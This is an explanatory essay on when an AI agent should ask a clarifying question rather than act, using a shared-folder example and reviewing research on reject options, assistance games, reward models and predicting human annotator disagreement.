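# When an AI agent should stop and ask because people would disagree about what to do

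## The choice between acting and asking

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person, such as editing files, sending messages or buying things. The person's instructions almost never cover every choice in the task, so the agent has to either guess or stop and ask. A wrong guess may do irreversible damage, but an agent that asks about everything saves its user little work. One proposal is for the agent to stop when it predicts that people would disagree about the choice. If a substantial share of people would want one action and a substantial share would want another in the same situation, the agent's guess about what its own user wants is weak.

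Suppose a user tells an agent to tidy a shared project folder before Monday's client meeting. The folder holds about forty files saved by five colleagues, with names like "proposal FINAL" and "proposal final 2 (use this)", along with a dozen old drafts. The agent has to choose a naming scheme, such as date first or topic first, and decide whether it may delete the drafts. Some people like sorting by date, while others struggle to find files that way. Some would want the drafts gone before the client sees the folder, while others would keep them in case someone asks who changed a price. File names are easy to change back, but deleted drafts may be gone for good, and some of them belong to colleagues.

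### The responses open to the agent

The agent has more courses than silent action and a question:

- Act: it renames the files date first and moves on to the next job.
- Act on a stated assumption: it renames them and adds, "I put the date first, because most of the files already had one."
- Present options: it shows two sample listings, one by date and one by topic, and the user picks.
- Ask a clarifying question: "Do you usually look for these files by date or by topic?"
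- Ask permission: "May I permanently delete the twelve old drafts?"
- Defer: it leaves the drafts alone until the user, or the colleague who wrote them, has decided.
- Refuse: if the user wants the drafts gone because the client's lawyers have asked to see them, it declines to delete them.

Clarifying questions and permission questions look alike, and many tests of agents count them together. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short scenarios, separates them because they call for different remedies. An agent that asks which of two identically named reports the user means lacks a fact, whereas one that asks whether it may permanently delete a file can know every fact and still lack approval. People can disagree about whether an agent should ask, as well as about what it should do. The three annotators who labelled the scenarios agreed more about whether the agent should hold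 back at all than about which response it should give instead (0.543 against 0.437, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). All three chose the same response in only 79 of the 156 scenarios.

### Why other people's wishes are evidence

Imagine that the agent knows nothing about its user beyond the instruction. If ninety in a hundred people who gave that instruction would want the drafts kept, "this user wants them kept" is a sensible first guess, with a one in ten chance of being wrong. Statisticians often put this kind of guess into a hierarchical model:

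$$\beta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is a list of the weights that user $i$ gives to the features of an option (sorts by date, short names, nothing lost), $\mu$ is the average list across users, and $\Sigma$ describes how much users vary around the average. The guess for a new user starts at $\mu$. This is a good guess about almost anyone when $\Sigma$ is small, but when $\Sigma$ is large, as it may well be for file names, the average can describe hardly any actual person. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) adds that past choices inform the guess only if the earlier users come from the same population of preferences and did a comparable task. For example, how a law firm keeps its case files is poor evidence of how a design studio would want to keep its own.

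Medicine has put numbers on how far such evidence goes. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared two ways of predicting what patients would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. One was to ask a surrogate, usually a relative. The other was a crude rule drawn from surveys of the American public: assume that the patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise assume not. In the same hypothetical scenarios the rule matched the patients' own answers 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. A rule with nothing in it about the individual did as well as people who knew the patient. (These were the easier scenarios. Across all sixteen studies that the researchers drew on, surrogates were right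 about 68% of the time.)

The rule also shows why such evidence is not conclusive. Because it predicts what the majority would want, it is always wrong about people who would want treatment even in a permanent coma, however strongly they feel. Some critics also object to using group data even when the predictions are accurate. They hold that respect for a patient requires a prediction from that patient's own values, and that demographic averages cannot supply one. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) recount this objection in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* and propose to answer it by fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own writings and records. The agent can do something similar more easily by looking at how this user has arranged other folders.

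Without such evidence about the user, the choice depends on how evenly people are split. If the split is 90 to 10, the agent can reasonably assume that a user it doesn't know agrees with the majority, at least where a mistake would do little harm. But following the majority when the split is 55 to 45 disappoints nearly half of all users.

### Doubt about facts, doubt about wishes, and disagreement

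An agent that hesitates over the drafts may lack a fact, such as whether the server keeps a backup or which draft the client has already seen. It seldom needs to ask the user about facts, because it can open the version history or search the outbox. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,022 steps from a test in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers. Of the cases where information was at issue, 89.1% concerned the state of the world and 10.9% concerned something on the user's side. In one failure case, the agent asks a customer for a ticket number that it could have looked up. In another, it looks everything up but never asks what the customer meant by a "later" flight, and books the wrong one.

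An agent is in doubt about the user's wishes when it has all the facts and still cannot tell what the user wants. Having several valid options does not by itself create this doubt. A prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent consider whether a real user would be content with any valid option or most likely had something specific in mind and left it out. A user would usually be content with either hyphens or underscores in a file name, but would usually have specific drafts in mind when asking the agent to delete some.

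Li and colleagues turned the distinction between facts and wishes into a calculation. The model proposes $K$ readings of the user's goal and, under each reading $k$, assigns probabilities $p_k$ to its possible next actions. Let $\bar p$ be the average of these, and $H$ the entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Then

$$H(\bar p) = \Big[H(\bar p) - \tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_k H(p_k)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_k H(p_k)$$

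The bracket is large when different readings lead to different actions, and the last term is large when the agent cannot choose an action even when it knows which reading is right. For example, "tidy" could equally well mean making the folder look neat for the client, which calls for deleting files, or making things easy to find, which calls for keeping everything. If the agent knows what to do under each reading, the bracket is one bit and the last term is zero, so it should ask the user. If it is evenly split between deleting and keeping under both readings because it has not checked for a backup, the bracket is zero and the last term is one bit, so it should check. When both are high, it should ask first, because what it needs to look up may depend on what the user wants.

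Disagreement among people is a fact about a population, and it differs from uncertainty in the agent. An agent can be certain that office workers disagree about date-first names and also certain that this user, whose other folders all start with the date, wants the date first. It can also be confident about a question that divides people, because the readings in the calculation above all come from one model and may agree where a hundred people would not.

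An agent can't safely treat its own low confidence as a sign that people would disagree. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) tested eight image-recognition models on pictures that many people had labelled, and found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 between the models' uncertainty and the labellers' disagreement. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) compared a model's confidence in content moderation with the fraction of human raters who gave each verdict. The two matched poorly, and the standard statistical correction only partly fixed this. Asking the model several narrower questions and measuring how much its answers varied revealed disagreement that its confidence in a single answer had missed. Neither study tested agents choosing actions, so the gap may be wider or narrower for them.

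### Preference data and reward models

Developers have a large record of what people want from language models, which they call preference data. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, named after the training method (RLHF), describes how they collect it. A labeler reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The chosen response only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong. Some early projects had labelers grade the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers kept only which response the labeler preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that instructions, time pressure and cultural habits also influence labelers, and that two reasonable labelers may disagree.

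From these comparisons developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate a response. The usual kind gives each response a single score $r$ and converts the difference between two scores into a probability, using a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the preference margin, here averaged over many people. A margin of zero predicts that labelers will split evenly between A and B, and a margin of 2.2 predicts that nine in ten will choose A.

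An agent can't reliably detect disagreement among users from a single reward-model score. If a hundred labelers compare date-first with topic-first names and fifty choose each, the two schemes get equal scores whether the labelers felt strongly or tossed a coin. A margin near zero can therefore mean that nobody minds, in which case the agent should go ahead, or that half of all users will be annoyed whatever it does. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the course that goes with the textbook, describes the score as a compression of tone, honesty, length and taste together with the annotator's own psychology and culture. It also lists whether disagreement between labelers is noise or signal as one of the field's open questions. Ordinary reward-model training treats that disagreement as noise.

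### Earlier work

The idea that a program should sometimes decline to answer goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on programs that sort inputs into categories, according to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out how a system's errors fall as it rejects more cases. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of $\lambda$. If the most likely category has probability $p$, answering has an expected penalty of $1 - p$, so the program should reject whenever $p$ is below $1 - \lambda$. Later work, including *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where an input falls between categories, from novelty rejection, where it resembles nothing in the training data. Ambiguity is closer to disagreement between people, though Chow's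 problem assumes a true category that somebody could look up.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) considers how software should help a user who may be busy. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability $p$ that the user would want to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Two of the paper's twelve principles are that software should consider how much a needless interruption would bother the user, and that when uncertain it should do less but do it correctly. For example, when LookOut could not determine the day, it showed the whole week. If the user ignored its question, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

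Horvitz chose between the three responses by expected utility. The value of acting is

$$p \cdot u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p) \cdot u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

with matching sums for asking and for doing nothing. The best response changes at two values of $p$. To see this with the drafts, let $p$ be the probability that the user wants them deleted. Score the right outcome 1, the wrong one 0, and a question 0.75 either way, since it leads to the right outcome at the price of an interruption. The agent should leave the drafts alone when $p$ is below 25%, delete them when it is above 75%, and ask in between. If the drafts go to a recycle bin, an unwanted deletion is less of a disaster. Score it 0.5, and the threshold for acting drops to 50%. These figures are only illustrative, but the pattern is Horvitz's: the same doubt can justify a question in one setting and action in another.

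LookOut considered one goal at a time, whereas assistance games allow for a range of things a person might want. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced these games in 2014 as problems with a hidden goal, and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave them their best-known form. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity $\theta$ that represents what the human wants. Only the human can observe $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human. Nobody has to program the robot to ask or instruct the human to teach, because asking and teaching both raise the shared reward.

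One of their examples concerns office supplies. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and $\theta$ is the weight the human puts on paperclips, with the rest on staples. If the robot's average estimate of $\theta$ is $m$, it expects the paperclips to be worth $90m$ and the staples $90(1-m)$, while the mixed batch is worth 50 regardless of $\theta$. The robot does best to hedge with the mixed batch when $m$ is between 4/9 and 5/9, and otherwise to make 90 of whichever item it expects the human to value more.

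For years researchers could solve only simple assistance games, with fewer than twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the game Minecraft without being told the plan, with more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. A simulated player working with the assistant placed and broke about 158 blocks instead of 200 and finished more of the house. The paper also argues that RLHF discourages a model from asking or hedging because it rewards single responses that labelers rate highly. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends assistance games to agents that converse in ordinary language, and allows for users who correct the agent after it has acted.

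### The order of the decision

An assistance game needs a starting probability for each thing the user might want, and when the user is a stranger, those probabilities have to come from other people. The agent with the folder therefore begins by predicting whether people would disagree about the names and the drafts, and why, since a missing detail and a difference in taste need different remedies. It then estimates the value of information, meaning how much better the outcome would be on average if it had the answer before acting, and weighs that against the burden of interrupting the user. Next, it has to decide whose preference should count, because some of the drafts belong to colleagues who gave no instruction. If people would disagree about whether the agent may delete anything at all, it needs approval, which more information about tastes can't provide. Finally, it chooses whether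 to respond with a question, a pair of sample listings, or new file names and a note about the assumption behind them.

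## Predicting whether people would disagree, and why

Suppose everyone in one group rates option A 4.1 out of 5 and option B 4.0. In a second group, 51% rate A 5 and B 1, while the other 49% rate A 1 and B 5. The second group's averages are 3.04 for A and 2.96 for B, so its preference margin is 0.08, almost the same as the 0.1 in the first group, where everyone agrees.

An agent that knows nothing about its user should choose A in both situations. When everybody slightly prefers A, learning this user's preference doesn't improve the result. When people are divided, an agent that knew the preference could always score 5, while always choosing A scores 3.04 on average, so knowing the preference adds 1.96 points. In the shared folder, the choice between hyphens and underscores is probably a case of mild agreement or indifference, and deleting the old drafts is closer to the divided case.

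### Indifference and polarisation

Counting votes doesn't distinguish these situations either. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a margin of 0.1 into a vote of about 52 to 48, which is close to the divided group's vote of 51 to 49.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that more votes of this kind would not help. They consider anonymous labelers who each have to choose A or B once. An even vote could then come from any of these populations:

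- Noise: each person wavers and would choose A half the time.
- Lasting disagreement: half the people would always choose A and half would always choose B.
- Hidden ties: nobody has a preference, and everybody flips a coin because the form has no box for "I don't mind".

Their proof uses three quantities. The average direction $\mu$ runs from −1, where everybody chooses B, to 1, where everybody chooses A. The lasting disagreement $\tau$ is the variance of individual people's leanings. The share $\alpha$ counts the answers that would be neither A nor B if the form allowed it. Votes reveal $\mu$, because the share choosing A is $(1+\mu)/2$, but they only limit the other two:

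$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

With an even vote, $\mu$ is zero, so $\tau$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Even a lopsided vote leaves some doubt. A result of 90 to 10 may mean that one person in ten really wants B, or that eight in ten want A and the other two chose at random.

Two changes to the form solve the problem. The first is to ask the same person the same question twice. If the disagreement is lasting, two people give different answers half the time, but one person gives the same answer both times. If it comes from noise or hidden ties, one person's two answers differ as often as two people's answers do. The rate at which two people differ minus the rate at which one person's answers differ is exactly $\tau/2$. The second change is to add the missing box, which reveals $\alpha$ directly. In simulated data, a rule that used only votes stayed near chance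 at choosing how to handle each disagreement, and only a rule that also used both the repeated answers and the added box reliably got all of them right.

The extra box still needs interpreting, because Saravanan and colleagues group together ties, refusals and options that a person can't compare. A user who ticks it when asked about hyphens or underscores probably doesn't mind which the agent uses, but one who ticks it for "delete the drafts or keep them all" may care a good deal and may want the drafts archived instead.

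### How often people disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of real preference data. The researchers obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets previously public only in combined form. In MultiPref (10,000 pairs of responses), four annotators judged each pair as a slight preference, a significant preference or a tie. In HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs), three to five annotators rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between two responses as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

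A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref 39% of pairs were diverging, and in HelpSteer2 24% were. Pairs where each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it were rarer, at 11% in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

These lower figures are the better starting point for an agent, since one dissenter among four annotators is weak evidence that the public is split. If 90% of people prefer A, four people picked at random will still include both opinions 34% of the time. Four annotators can also miss a real split, since four people picked at random from an evenly divided public will all agree one time in eight.

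How often people agree varies by task. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. An automated judge giving binary verdicts scored 0.93 on those turns, but 0.755 on turns where no label had a majority. An agent's own guesses are also likely to be worse when people disagree.

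### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well (about 0.6 after correction for chance). One pair can have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100. The last column lists suggestions for what an agent could do, which the researchers did not test.

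| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response introduces itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% | Ask a clarifying question, or act on a stated assumption |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% | Give the short version and offer more |
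| Format | A numbered list or sections with headings | 20% | 32% | Copy the format of the user's other work |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% | Present options |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, with more or less physics | 10% | 10% | Judge the level from the user's own wording |
| Safety | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% | Follow a rule set in advance |
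| Capability | A garbled sum that one response attempts and the other calls impossible | 4% | 4% | Try it and state the assumption |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% | Follow a rule set in advance |
| Two ways of refusing | Two objections to a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% | Choose one without asking |
| Errors | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% | Check the facts |

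Of the causes of disagreement, only an underspecified task clearly calls for a clarifying question. Length is the most common cause in both datasets, but a user who finds an answer too long can ask for a shorter one. An agent that stopped at every predicted disagreement would therefore ask many questions about things the user could easily fix afterwards. When people disagree about safety, the user's answer may not resolve the disagreement, because the objection comes from somebody else. Asking the user may not help when one annotator has missed an error either, because the user could miss it too.

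Knowing the cause is therefore about as useful to an agent as knowing that people disagree. But these figures come from chat answers, and agents also do things that a chat reply cannot. Disagreement about the naming scheme in the shared folder is plainly about format. Disagreement about deleting the drafts comes partly from underspecification, but none of the ten causes covers the fact that some drafts belong to colleagues.

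### Preferences that reverse with the context

Some apparent disagreements arise because people imagine different situations. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, use the question "Why is the sky blue?" as an example. Of two responses, one explains how light behaves and the other starts with a flashlight. People might agree about which is better for a scientist and which is better for a five-year-old, but disagree when they aren't told who is asking.

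The researchers divide the error in a predicted preference into two parts. Let $\Delta$ be how much better A is than B for this user, $c$ the user's actual context, and $\hat c$ the context that the model guesses. A hat over $\Delta$ marks a prediction. Then

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right is the error that would remain if the model had the correct context. The second is how far the prediction shifts because the model inferred the wrong one. Asking about the context can reduce only the second term. Suppose the agent predicts that a user who is preparing for the client would rate deleting 3 points above keeping, and that a user who wants a complete record would rate it 3 points below. Confusing the two contexts then shifts the prediction by 6 points. For a choice between hyphens and underscores,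 the prediction may be the same in both contexts, in which case asking which one applies would not improve it.

To test how much context helps a model pick the better response, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 paired examples in which changing the context reverses which response is better. In one, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An opening full of nutritional facts and history is better for a nutrition class, while one about restaurant sales is better for a business competition. Without the context, every model they tested chose correctly 49% to 52% of the time, which is about chance, as the researchers intended. GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 90% of the time when given one sentence stating what mattered in the response, and 75% when given a description of the user's situation instead. A smaller model that they trained on such examples scored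 98.5% with the sentence and 96% with the description.

The researchers designed these artificial examples to be easy once the context is known. Still, the gap between 90% and 75% suggests that an agent asking "Should the client or your team find this folder easiest to use?" may help more than asking "What is this folder for?", because the first question leaves less for the model to work out.

An agent can sometimes use a record of a user's past choices instead of asking. The researchers invented five users and had GPT-4 Turbo label the examples as each of them would. With no information about the user, their trained model agreed with these labels 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 64% with a profile inferred from two earlier choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the user's real profile. However, models do not always use what they are told. When instructed to prefer bad responses,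 several models kept choosing the good ones.

### Why a small margin is a poor detector

An agent could treat a small margin between two reward-model scores as a warning, since a margin of zero predicts an even vote. During training, the developers adjust the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

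Developers usually record only the majority choice for each pair, so a three-to-one vote has the same effect on training as a four-to-none vote. If they keep every vote, the margin that best fits a single pair is $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share who chose A. This is 1.1 when A wins three votes to one and zero when the vote is even. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that this kind of model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin.

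Zhang and colleagues trained such reward models from Llama 3 8B, a small language model Meta released in 2024, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They also trained a regression model to predict each response's average helpfulness rating. On HelpSteer2, its predicted ratings for the two responses differed by 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and by 0.86 where most called it a tie. Where annotators had significant preferences in both directions, the gap was 1.34, so the predictions for these pairs resembled those for pairs with a clear winner.

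The researchers measured detection with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the detector gives a higher warning score to a randomly chosen pair with strong disagreement than to a randomly chosen pair without it. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Using a small margin as the warning gave an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49, including for two large published reward models with 27 billion and 70 billion parameters. Scores below 0.5 mean that the margins were, if anything, slightly larger where people strongly disagreed. This makes sense if near-ties mostly involve similar responses and people strongly disagree only when responses differ noticeably. Prompting a language model to act as a judge didn't solve the problem. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner for 73.1% of pairs on which annotators agreed and 76.0%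 of pairs on which they strongly disagreed.

### Adding a margin term

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to make the single score more sensitive to disagreement. For each training pair they had Llama 3 70B choose between the responses ten times. They then calculated

$$m = \frac{|k - 5|}{5}$$

where $k$ is the number of times it chose the second response. Ten identical choices give $m = 1$, nine out of ten give 0.8, and five out of ten give zero. The researchers subtracted $m$ from the margin inside the training formula. To do equally well on a pair with a high $m$, the model has to put the chosen response further ahead, while on a contested pair it faces no such demand.

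The researchers tested the result on 150 pairs of responses. Three people estimated how many in ten would prefer each response, and the researchers compared these estimates with the model's predicted vote. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at about 0.80 on prompts with one right answer. The test was small, and the correlation fell on prompts from two of the six sources.

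The examples given for the method show its limit. When the question is which season is best, one pair of answers is "Fall" and "Autumn", and another is "Fall" and "Summer". Ten simulated choices may well divide evenly on both pairs, which gives $m = 0$ for both. A better forecast of the vote is useful, but an agent also has to know whether the people who lose would mind.

### Reward models that predict a spread

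A distributional reward model predicts how much people's ratings vary as well as how high they are on average. Zhang and colleagues built two. Their mean-and-variance model works as follows:

1. It reads a prompt and a response, and predicts the average rating $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of people's ratings, which it assumes follow a bell curve.
2. For two responses it works out a bell curve for the difference between one person's ratings. The mean is $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B}$. The correlation $\rho$ allows for people who rate similar responses alike.
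3. It cuts this curve into labels. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference.
4. Training adjusts the predictions until the area under each part of the curve matches the share of annotators who gave that label.
5. To detect disagreement, the researchers compute $|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$, where they choose $\lambda$ on separate data. A low value is a warning.

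Suppose two responses have the same average and $\rho$ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts that 76% of people will call a tie and hardly anyone will have a significant preference. If both are 1.5, it predicts only 19% ties, with 24% of people significantly preferring each response. An ordinary reward model would give a margin of zero in both cases.

The five-class model predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 instead of using a bell curve. Its warning score for a response is the probability of a 1 multiplied by the probability of a 5. If 51% of people rate a response 5 and 49% rate it 1, the score is about 0.25, the highest possible. The score is zero if everybody rates the response 3, but also if half rate it 2 and half rate it 4, so it can miss more moderate disagreement.

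The table compares these models with a Bradley–Terry model and an earlier mean-and-variance method. The earlier method was trained only on which response each annotator preferred, not on how strongly they preferred it. Accuracy is how often a model gave the higher score to the response an annotator chose.

| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
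|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority choices | 66% | 0.46 | 68% | 0.48 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 53% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, with strength | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |
| Five classes | – | – | 66% | 0.65 |

Recording how strongly people felt improved the mean-and-variance model on both measures, and Fang and colleagues give a likely reason. When the data contain only choices, multiplying every average and standard deviation by the same number doesn't change the predicted votes. For example, the model predicts a 76% vote for A whether the averages are 0.1 apart with standard deviations of 0.1 or 2 apart with standard deviations of 2. But someone who disagrees with the majority loses little in the first case and may lose a lot in the second. The cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 fix the scale.

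Fang and colleagues fix the scale differently, by also recording whether each response passes a low and a high standard of quality. For example, if the standards are 2 and 4, and 84% of people put a response above 2 while 16% put it above 4, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the average is still 3 but the standard deviation is 2. These extra labels made reward models built on small Llama 3 models more accurate. However, the labels came from other AI models, and the main tests measured how well the reward models predicted preferences, not how well they detected disagreement.

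Even an accurate spread for each response can mislead an agent. Suppose half of people give both A and B a 5, and the other half give both a 1. The ratings of each response vary enormously, yet nobody cares which one the agent chooses. An agent could detect this from the correlation $\rho$, but Zhang and colleagues used it only in training and left it out of their warning score. An agent needs to predict how each person's ratings of the two responses differ.

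### A newer model with several peaks

A bell curve also has the wrong shape for a divided public. If half the ratings are 1s and half are 5s, the curve peaks near 3, a rating nobody chose. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) doesn't assume any shape. Its model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt and response, to produce a possible rating. Repeating this 32 times gives a collection of ratings that can have several peaks.

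They compared these collections with the individual HelpSteer2 ratings. The model predicted several separate peaks for 37.6% of responses whose helpfulness ratings were within one point of each other, and for 63.2% of responses that had received both low and high ratings. The model had learned something about disagreement, but it raised many false alarms. If an agent treated several peaks as a warning, about one in three of the responses it flagged would have both low and high ratings, compared with about 24% of all responses in the dataset.

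Although this result dates from September 2026, Wang and colleagues built their model on a version of Llama 3 8B, as Zhang and colleagues had done. They kept the language model unchanged and trained only the part that produces ratings. The results for distributional reward models are therefore weak evidence of what a reward model built on a leading 2026 language model could do.

### Whether such scores could justify an interruption

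An AUROC of 0.65 is better than chance, but strong disagreement is rare, so most warnings will be false. In HelpSteer2, 15% of pairs involve strong disagreement, which would be 150 out of 1,000 choices. Suppose the five-class model's warning scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for those pairs and one for all the others. An agent that sets its threshold to catch half of the strong disagreements would then ask about those 75 choices and also about 250 others, so only 23% of its questions would concern strong disagreement.

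Raising the threshold doesn't help enough. If the agent wrongly stops at only 5% of the harmless choices, it asks 63 questions, of which about 20 concern strong disagreement, and it misses the other 130. If it used the mean-and-variance model on MultiPref, where strong disagreement is rarer, and caught half the cases, about 15% of its questions would be useful. The AUROC would have to be about 0.83 for the agent to catch half of the disagreements and have half of its questions concern a real one.

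These reward models are therefore too weak to justify interrupting someone based on their scores alone. They could still trigger less disruptive steps, such as checking how the user arranged earlier folders or adding a line stating the assumption behind the file names, because a false alarm would then waste little of anyone's time. The scores also don't measure how much harm a wrong guess would do, which an agent has to consider when deciding whether to ask.

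A detector can be more useful for the prompts it ranks highest than its average score suggests. Zhang and colleagues ran the five-class model on WildBench, a collection of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them the responses differed over whether to comply or refuse, and 8 were underspecified. Most had a recognisable source of disagreement, but only the 8 underspecified ones clearly called for a clarifying question.

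### Asking language models how people would vote

A general language model can also predict disagreement without special training. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared several ways of doing this on hate speech, emotions and the HelpSteer2 preferences. One was to ask the model what percentage of annotators would choose a label, and another was to ask it for the most likely label ten times and count the answers. Asking for a percentage tracked the variation in people's answers better in 95% of the comparisons, while repeated answers were better at predicting the majority's choice.

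The predictions for HelpSteer2 were still poor. The correlation between predicted and actual variation was 0.23 in the best setting, compared with 0.46 for hate speech. Ni and colleagues also tested the models on items where at least a third of the annotators were in the minority. In the best setting, the HelpSteer2 predictions for these items were off by 18 percentage points on average, which is no better than always guessing an even split, since that guess can't be off by more than 17 points.

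Ordinary chat models usually improved when prompted to reason step by step. But models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did worse than ordinary models in 82% of the comparisons on heavily disputed items, and making them reason for longer brought no reliable gain. The researchers read 40 cases where the two kinds of model made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary model took people's different backgrounds into account.

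Human data helped on most tasks. Small models that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of annotators' answers often beat much larger models that had only a prompt. On a random sample of HelpSteer2, however, the small models' predictions of where people would disagree had almost no correlation with actual disagreement (0.02 at best). Disagreement about chat preferences seems hard to predict with any method.

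Having one model imitate different people has worked badly so far. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) gave a model the writings of individual experts and had it answer as each of them, and the answers hardly varied. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that persona descriptions explain only a small part of the variation between people, and that models' judgements vary less than people's.

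*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* found that answers from different companies' models differed much more than answers from several models made by one company. The researchers then had GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label 825 remarks that experts had already labelled. The more the three models disagreed, the less often their majority answer matched the experts' label.

The largest recent comparison is by Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies for classification tasks, then gave the same instructions to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They measured disagreement among the models as $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answered yes. This is zero when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. On the tasks that people coded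 more consistently, average model disagreement was 0.075 for texts where the three human coders agreed and 0.25 where they differed. On the less consistent tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.24.

Two dissenters among the 13 models would produce a value of about 0.25. An agent that asked only when the models split evenly would therefore miss many of the cases that divide people, so agents should treat even a few dissenting models as a warning. Running a dozen models before every choice would be slow, so the method suits rare and important decisions such as deleting the drafts.

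Other work on recent models gives mixed results. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "Hard to Say" to questions about court opinions, and found them less certain on the questions where human annotators agreed less. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) found that models could name the emotion in a text but did not match how unsure people were about it. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), which is closer to the work of coding agents, compared experts' views on matters such as commenting with those of models including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. It warns that a model that always leans the same way can match the typical expert by accident.

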